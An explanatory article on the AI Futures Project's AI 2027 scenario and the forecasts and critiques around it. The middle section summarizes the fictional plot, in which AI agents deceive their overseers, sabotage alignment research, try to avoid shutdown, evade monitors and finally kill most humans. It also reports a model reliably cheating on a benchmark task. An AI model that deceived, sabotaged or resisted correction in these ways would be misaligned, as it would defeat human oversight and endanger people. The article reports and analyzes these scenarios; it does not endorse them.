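# The AI Futures Project and its AI 2027 scenario

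## The group and the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that forecasts how advanced AI will develop. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published online on April 3, 2025. It describes how AI could take over AI research and surpass the best humans in every field by the end of 2027. The story splits into two branches in October 2027. Nearly all humans die in one, and a small committee of American executives and officials ends up holding power over everyone else in the other. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present the scenario as their best guess about what superhuman AI would look like. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they recommend neither ending.

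### People and money

The scenario is a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), the use of more computation at the time of use to get better answers, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander lists the misses in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but readers can check the dates.

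About a year after the post, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo as a governance researcher to work on scenario planning. He had promised readers an installment on 2027 and beyond, but he could not speculate freely in public while at the company, and he never published it. In 2024 he broke with OpenAI, which the *New York Times* covered, and called on the leading AI companies to be more transparent. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the missing installment.

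Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, recalled in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, founder of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined around mid-2024, and all three worked on every part of the plot. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, joined part-time and made the forecasts of computing power and security. Jonas Vollmer, then chief operating officer, gave feedback and helped run exercises and build the website, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. He also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund with an early stake in the AI company Anthropic. Alexander volunteered from October 2024 and rewrote several drafts to make them readable. Lifland thinks those rewrites were probably a very large part of the scenario's success.

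Most of the AI Futures Project's money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, and from one major individual donor whom the group does not name. In December 2026 the group had a staff of seven: Kokotajlo as executive director, Larsen and Lifland as research leads, Dean and Brendan Halstead as researchers, Lauren Mangla as managing director and Nicole Sanna as chief of staff. Vollmer and Miles Kodama are no longer on the staff, though the group still counted Kodama in its core team in September.

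### Timelines, takeoff, median and mode

The group forecasts timelines and takeoff separately. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as being able to do all the programming at an AI company. Takeoff is the period from the automation of coding or research to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A forecaster can expect takeoff to start late and go quickly, or the reverse.

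A single forecast date summarizes a spread of probabilities over many years, often by its median or mode. The median is the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after, and the mode is the single most likely date. When the spread has a long late tail, as AI forecasts usually do, the mode is earlier than the median.

In a blog post on reactions to the scenario, the AI Futures Project gave an example of how this happens. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a market crash, a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance of serious public unrest, any of which would delay AI. Each is unlikely, so a writer who picks the most likely event at every step leaves out all three. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. AI progress is therefore faster on the most likely path than on the typical one.

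When the work began, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of rapidly self-improving AI was 2027. Alexander wrote that by publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and that other team members, including Alexander himself, had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and Lifland recalls that everyone on the team had it at or near their most likely year.

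### The story up to the vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period of the scenario, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, "many times" according to the PDF edition. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the race to advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Their forecasts after that are much less certain, because from 2027 the AIs in the story speed up the research that produces those trends.

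In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the AI agents of mid-2025 are clumsy and expensive, while specialized coding agents quietly become useful. By the end of that year, a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest data centers in the world, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's new model, Agent-1, takes about 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did, and the company values its ability to help with AI research above its other skills. *AI 2027* argues that competition pushes companies to develop this skill first, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and a company that starts this loop early gains a growing lead over American rivals and China.

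AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to track how much AI speeds up AI research. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. It excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

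| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which automates coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |
| December 2027 (race ending) | Agent-5, a superintelligence | 2,000 |

In mid-2026, China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so its government nationalizes AI research around one company, DeepCent, and builds a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear plant. DeepCent still lags, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Using an insider's credentials, they get into about 25 servers, copy some 4% of the 2.5-terabyte file from each, and finish in under two hours. In its summary of the scenario,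 the AI Futures Project explains the theft by saying that no American AI project is on track to keep out a determined state by 2027. As a result of the theft, OpenBrain's lead is down to two months by August, and its leaders cite that thin margin whenever someone proposes slowing down.

Automated coding arrives in March 2027, after thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two advances. The first lets a model feed its internal state directly back to itself. Today's language models have to pass their reasoning along in fragments of text that hold about 17 bits each. The new channel could carry over a thousand times as much, but people cannot read it. The second advance is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or lets many copies work together, then trains the next version to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process.

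The result is Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra coding labor brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research slow it down. For example, the models are still weak at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

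The public sees little of this because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in house. In July 2027 it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The President considers nationalizing the company but holds off and tightens security instead. By August the White House has contingency plans for taking computing power from OpenBrain's American rivals and for striking data centers in China.

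Agent-4 follows in September, and it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. AI 2027 attributes this to training. OpenBrain rewards success at hard tasks but can check honesty only in narrow areas where right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. Elsewhere, a claim that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. As a result, Agent-3 wants to look good to its overseers. Agent-4, trained far more intensely, develops its own drives, roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

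Agent-4 is more or less caught, though the evidence falls short of proof. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as though it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government forms an oversight committee with the company, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

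Much of the plot depends on OpenBrain's adoption, in March 2027, of AI reasoning that humans can't read. The authors concede that the first AIs to automate research may still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### The race and the slowdown

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Some quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and by November Agent-4 has designed Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. During 2028 the US and China, each warned by its own AI about the other's weapons, set up special zones without the usual regulation, where robots build factories that build more robots. In 2029 the two countries' AIs arrange a peace treaty under which one new system replaces them.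 That system serves only the AIs' goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Until then the AIs need no coup, because people keep giving them authority, both because they are useful and because a rival is always close behind.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why a superintelligence would wait more than two years. Lifland answered that it would lose very little by waiting and would first make sure its industry could run without people. He does not feel strongly about the exact timing. He also puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Extinction is thus one of the details they disagreed on, while the loss of control at the end of 2027 is central to the plot.

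In the scenario's other branch, the vote is 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can read its reasoning. By comparing that reasoning with the goals they intended, the researchers find a training method that works, and Safer-2 is properly aligned by January 2028. Each model then helps oversee a more capable successor, leading to a superintelligence, Safer-4, in April.

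OpenBrain can accept the delay only because the President shuts down the AI projects of its five closest American rivals and has them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. In July 2028 Safer-4 makes a deal with China's AI, which, unlike Safer-4, is misaligned. China's AI agrees to cooperate in exchange for resources in space. Prosperity follows, but the oversight committee still controls the AIs, and the good outcome depends on its members choosing to keep the 2028 election mostly fair.

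The team wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up even if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they could not come up with geopolitics they found realistic. In their view of the world, then, the good ending works only if alignment can be solved quickly.

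### Reception and objections

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. In their introduction to a 2026 podcast episode on the group's later work, Rodriguez and Cox write that millions have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, gave feedback on the text and recommended it on the website's front page. He endorsed it in limited terms, writing that scenarios like this help people notice important questions and that nobody has a crystal ball.

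The title drew immediate criticism. Max Harms, who agrees with much of the scenario, observed in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, that as far as he knew nobody involved expected events to move as fast as the story. A warning with a year in its name also loses force if that year passes before the events happen, and the authors' own median forecasts implied that it probably would.

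The group had never hidden that its medians were later than 2027. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and told readers to think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. He said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland likewise says that moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of work. In November 2025 the group added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been the mode and that the medians were later. Using Kokotajlo's most likely year is a fair defense of the story but a weaker defense of the title, since few readers take a year on a cover to mean a mode. Lifland admits that the name made people fix on the date more than the team had anticipated.

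A related complaint is that the scenario is too precise, because every added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true as a whole. Lifland agrees that detail lowers the odds. The authors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but they had to fill in particulars that they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals they chose for the AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

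His defense is that vague forecasts are safer but teach less, and that a story made only of likely events would be too calm. If a wild event has a 3% chance each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. He thinks they should probably have included more such shocks. The group also offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, though few of the alternatives have been as good as Lifland hoped. It invited people who disagreed to bet, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit bet it $800 to $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than the 2021 post.

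Other critics questioned specific plot points. Harms doubted that a single American company would dominate. The group replied that most industries have a leader, and that during a very fast takeoff even a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. It has since partly conceded the point, and in its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals trail OpenBrain by just one month. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, would let the committee lock its memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much weaker at office politics than at research, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that anyone who finds this hard to believe can treat it as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

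Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the whole scenario. Twelve days after *AI 2027* came out, they published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The magazine Prospect called it "important, if much less hyped". By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, and not to a separate species. Their most recent statement, from November 2026, is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). It calls AI transformative but holds that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. It rejects what it calls technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will sweep such bottlenecks away, and attributes this belief to many heads of AI companies. The race ending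 of *AI 2027*, in which AI remakes government and industry within about two years, fits this description of technological determinism well.

The group came closest to answering this in 2025, when it replied to the policy writer Anton Leicht, who had argued that progress would slow as AI spread through the economy and met a backlash. The group agreed that these effects are real. But in its scenario, most of the development happens out of public view, before society has much to adapt to, and takes only about a year. Private demonstrations would keep investors funding it for that long.

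If that is right, slow institutions outside the company do little to delay superintelligence itself. They matter more after 2027, because robots, factories and medicines depend on the world outside the company. AI 2027 includes some delay in 2028, when new drugs still move through the American regulator at a pace it calls "excruciatingly slow". Otherwise, it assumes that fear of each other would make Washington and Beijing waive their own rules within months. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that institutions can move at this kind of speed.

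## The April 2025 forecasts and the dispute over their method

The group published a timelines forecast and a takeoff forecast alongside *AI 2027*, meant to show that the story's dates were plausible. Most of the later argument was about the timelines forecast, because everything in the story after March 2027 depends on automated coding arriving by then.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI companies will develop a "superhuman coder", the milestone that Agent-3 reaches in the story. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of an AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy finishes the coding tasks in AI research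 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers building and running experiments but not research taste, so the company may still need human scientists.

### Method 1: extending the time-horizon trend

METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, mostly programming, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In March 2025 this horizon was 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Method 1 estimates how many times the horizon must double before a model is a superhuman coder, and how long the doublings will take.

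METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 3.5 months from 2024 on, based on few data points. The forecasters settled on 4.5 months. They disagreed much more about the target. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, partly because the people METR tests have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, measured against the best engineers, but raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it times are often new to the code.

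Jurkovic's target, for example, is about 250 hours, which is 1,000 times 15 minutes, or almost exactly ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, reaching it would take 45 months, until December 2028.

The forecasters gave similar odds to a faster curve, which they called superexponential, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland put 45% on each curve and Jurkovic put 50% on the constant rate and 40% on the faster one. Both left 10% for a slowdown. On the faster curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

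4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings now take about 29 months, which brings the date forward to August 2027. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The faster curve therefore reaches infinity in December 2028, when the constant-rate curve reaches 250 hours.

The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the target. Lifland's target of ten working years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's 250 hours, which adds about 28 months at the constant rate but less than eight months on the faster curve.

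The full model adds about four months to this calculation for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. The forecasters also assume that AI speeds up work on algorithms along the way. In Lifland's median case, that speed-up grows from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, so even the "exponential" case accelerates in calendar time. The program draws most of its inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges and repeats the run thousands of times to get a spread of dates.

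### Method 2: a benchmark and the gaps beyond it

Lifland gives more weight to Method 2, which estimates each difference between test tasks and real work separately instead of accounting for them all with one very long time horizon. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, such as writing programs that train models. The forecasters used five, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

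The median person scores 0.12 on RE-Bench after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. The forecasters considered the benchmark "saturated", meaning it has little left to measure, at a score of 1.5, which was roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges for when AI would reach that score, with Lifland giving September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic giving August 2025 to November 2026.

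An AI that aces RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job. The tasks involve a few hundred lines of code and come with an automatic score. So the forecasters listed what would still be missing and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. These are their medians:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (about a month of work) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
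| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns total about 43, 33 and 75 months before the model shortens these times to account for AI speeding up research. Compared with the other two forecasters, FutureSearch expected longer tasks to be a smaller obstacle and almost everything else to be a larger one.

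FutureSearch's biggest worry was that AI agents would get less feedback on real projects than on RE-Bench. On the benchmark, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and checking again. Real projects have no such score, and an engineer has to work out what dozens of colleagues want while their goals keep changing. FutureSearch also thought that an AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes, and that practice material on that scale could be very hard to produce.

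Dan Schwarz writes in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that FutureSearch endorsed and used Method 2. FutureSearch's median forecast was January 2032 within the model and November 2033 after allowing for factors outside it. The gap between the 2028 and 2033 forecasts therefore comes largely from different guesses about the same list. Lifland conceded part of FutureSearch's point in his notes, writing that AI's progress on easily checked tasks kept surprising him, while its effect on real work was smaller than he expected.

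The resulting medians, with 80% ranges in brackets, were:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Method 1, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Method 2, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Method 2, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
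| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's overall median was later than the median from either of his models, because he thought the factors they left out were more likely to delay AI than to speed it up. His May revision followed suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns, meaning that each advance in software takes more research than the last. This change alone moved the median by 13 months in Method 1 and eight months in Method 2.

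### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stops growing. It then estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much faster the work would go with AI.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Time to next milestone without AI | Median date |
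|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, equal to the best human but faster and in many copies | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, vastly better at every cognitive task | 2,000x | – | April 2028 |

Nineteen years of research would take nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. Because the speed-up grows along the way, the simulation gives a little under four months. By the same logic, the 95-year gap takes about two months. The three medians add up to about nine months, but each estimate has a long tail of slower outcomes, so the median for the whole takeoff is about a year. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

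The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose it takes ten years of human research to build an AI equal to a company's median researcher, and five more to match the best. Total effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as large, so total effort has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best researcher takes ten more years instead of five, the same formula gives 60 years instead of 19.

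The speed-up estimates are no better supported. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster but speed up research only five times, and they call the second figure "just a guess". For the superhuman AI researcher, their first method multiplied the separate benefits and gave 417 times, which they rejected because it felt too high. Their other two methods gave 26 and 24 times. These drew on informal surveys, including one of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and another of five people from leading AI companies. The one-year takeoff is their own judgment run through a simulation, and its very wide range reflects what they knew better than its median does.

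### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast after going through its code. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered first in a comment and later at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected titotal's overall verdict that the model was bad.

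titotal's main target was the curve that reaches infinity. The forecasters had given it 40% or more of the probability with only a few lines of argument. One of those arguments, a footnote about companies releasing models sooner after training, pointed the wrong way if anything, and Lifland withdrew it. He also agreed that his thinking had been underdeveloped, yet he came out of the exchange wanting to give superexponential growth more weight than before.

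His main argument is that a time horizon compares AI with people. If an AI can do at least 80% of the tasks that people can do, at any length, its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition. A trend that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so at some point the doublings have to come faster. Lifland adds that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned them for a one-year project needs to learn little more for a two-year one.

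This is a good argument that the curve bends eventually, but titotal's objection to this particular curve holds up. The argument does not show that the curve was already bending in 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time. If each took 5% less time instead, the curve would reach infinity in September 2032, almost four years later. When Lifland tested his own intuitions, he concluded that the acceleration probably becomes substantial for tasks that take between weeks and months, and that the formula was too aggressive for shorter tasks.

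A related complaint was that the starting point hardly affects the forecast. If the 2025 time horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula above would still reach Jurkovic's target in under 45 months. Lifland replied that nobody should change the starting point alone. He argued that doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, so a much weaker AI would also start with a much longer doubling time. That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the current doubling time and the 10%. The April model treated the 10% as certain, and Lifland gave it a range in May.

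titotal did the most damage by running the model backward. It implied that a few years earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The cause was a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up algorithmic research 3.06 times, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing it moved the median back by nine months. The faster curve then fitted past data well, which Lifland put down largely to luck because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

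With the bug fixed and the May changes included, Lifland's Method 1 median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo rightly stress that 30% is still a serious possibility, but the revised forecast no longer made the scenario's date look more likely than not, as the April version had. Early speed-ups remained a weak point. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both methods that December, put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller early speed-ups.

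On Method 2, titotal noticed that the simulation used the forecasters' personal ranges instead of the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. Lifland defended adjusting a trend by judgment and pointed out that the ranges were in the write-up. But he essentially agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed a lack of time, and dropped it from the next model.

The last dispute was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed a curve running through METR's data to March 2027, with a note that each doubling got 15% easier. The model used 10%, and it had not generated the curve. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a real simulation run but ran out of time, and he later found that the code behind it did not produce the 15% curve either. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo and Alexander had posted new AI results that fell near the curve as support for their prediction, though Kokotajlo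 added that it was far too early to tell. Lifland apologized but argued that the mistake had understated the group's case, since the curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical path to March 2027. He may be right about the direction of the error, but readers who saw the new results match the curve had no way of knowing that it didn't come from the model.

These points reflect a disagreement about what such models are for. titotal thinks that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good record of matching data, and should choose plans that work however AI develops. Lifland replies that people cannot avoid the question of when AGI will arrive, because a decision such as whether to start law school depends on an assumption about it, even if they have no number in mind. He thinks a rough model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone.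 He agrees that plans should be robust but says that they also have to work if AGI comes early. That is a reasonable case for publishing a rough model, provided readers can see how rough it is. In December 2025 the group added a notice to both forecasts saying that they rely "substantially on intuitive judgment".

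## How the forecasts changed and how AI 2027 compares with events

On December 30, 2025, the group replaced its April forecasts with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation of timelines and takeoff that anyone can run with their own inputs on a public website. Its forecast for full automation of coding was years later than those of the April models. During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, and in November it again named 2027 as the likely year for AI to take over AI research.

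### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Stage 1 ends with the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task they think an automated coder could handle, then adjust the trend for factors that would slow or speed progress. Slower growth in chips, investment and staff would delay the automated coder's arrival. AI's help with its own development would bring it closer, and so would each doubling of the time horizon coming more easily than the last.

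Stage 2 runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The automated coder still lacks research taste. It lets a company set up experiments faster, but the experiments still need computing power. The length of the stage therefore depends on how much computing power limits the experiments, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

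In stage 3, AI does all the research, and better taste helps it build better AI, which in turn has better taste. But ideas get harder to find as research advances. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives.

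With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. In the 2025 takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the old rate and 45 at the new one. The full model is faster because it also includes growth in computing power. In 38% of its runs, improvements in taste alone are enough to make the doublings speed up.

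The new model also started takeoff later. With Lifland's median inputs, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. The old model had ignored part of the diminishing returns to software research and had assumed large early speed-ups, partly because of the bug that titotal's critique exposed. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year. Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research added about another year, as did revised estimates, mostly of time horizons. The group attributes more of the change to better modeling than to new evidence, which supports the critics who had called the April model too crude to be relied on so heavily.

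Lifland's own forecast moved less than his model's, because his median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 in April 2025. In December he again chose a later date than the model's, putting the automated coder in mid-2032 instead of late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found. Kokotajlo also chose a later date than his model's, by a year, but he still expected events to go roughly as in *AI 2027*, a year or two later.

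Newspapers reported a bigger reversal. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* carried similar stories. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The articles had compared the old mode, 2027, with new medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. They had also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the default setting used Lifland's inputs. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new modes very prominently, and it changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

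Comparisons also go wrong when they mix milestones, so the table keeps them apart.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Median (date of forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidly self-improving AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025) |
| Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 (April 2025) |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | 2030 (December 2025); mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Automated coder | Lifland | mid-2032 (December 2025); mid-2030 (April 2026) |
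| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | 2031 (December 2025); end of 2028 (August 2026); 2027 (November 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | 2027 (November 2026) |
| TED-AI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025); 2035 (January 2026); about mid-2033 (April 2026) |

TED-AI, short for top-expert-dominating AI, is AI that can match or beat leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The group usually means TED-AI when it says AGI.

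### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

In December, Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two. Companies had recently scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he doubted they could keep expanding it so quickly.

The slowdown had not come by April, when the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years of work to one. At a constant four months per doubling, models would reach the one-year horizon about six months sooner than the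 three-year one.

The forecasts still depended heavily on the time horizon an automated coder would have, which nobody could observe. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what that horizon would be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much faster than exponentially time horizons would grow. When Kokotajlo had assumed purely exponential growth the previous December and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for the automated coder became five years later, 2034.

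The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x in August 2026, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

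log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The starting point matters much more. If today's uplift is only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to the spring of 2030.

He took that bound from a METR study of software developers, which found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and probably too low, because more and more developers decline to join a study that makes them work without AI. At the other end, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, privately estimated 1.7x for research work as a whole.

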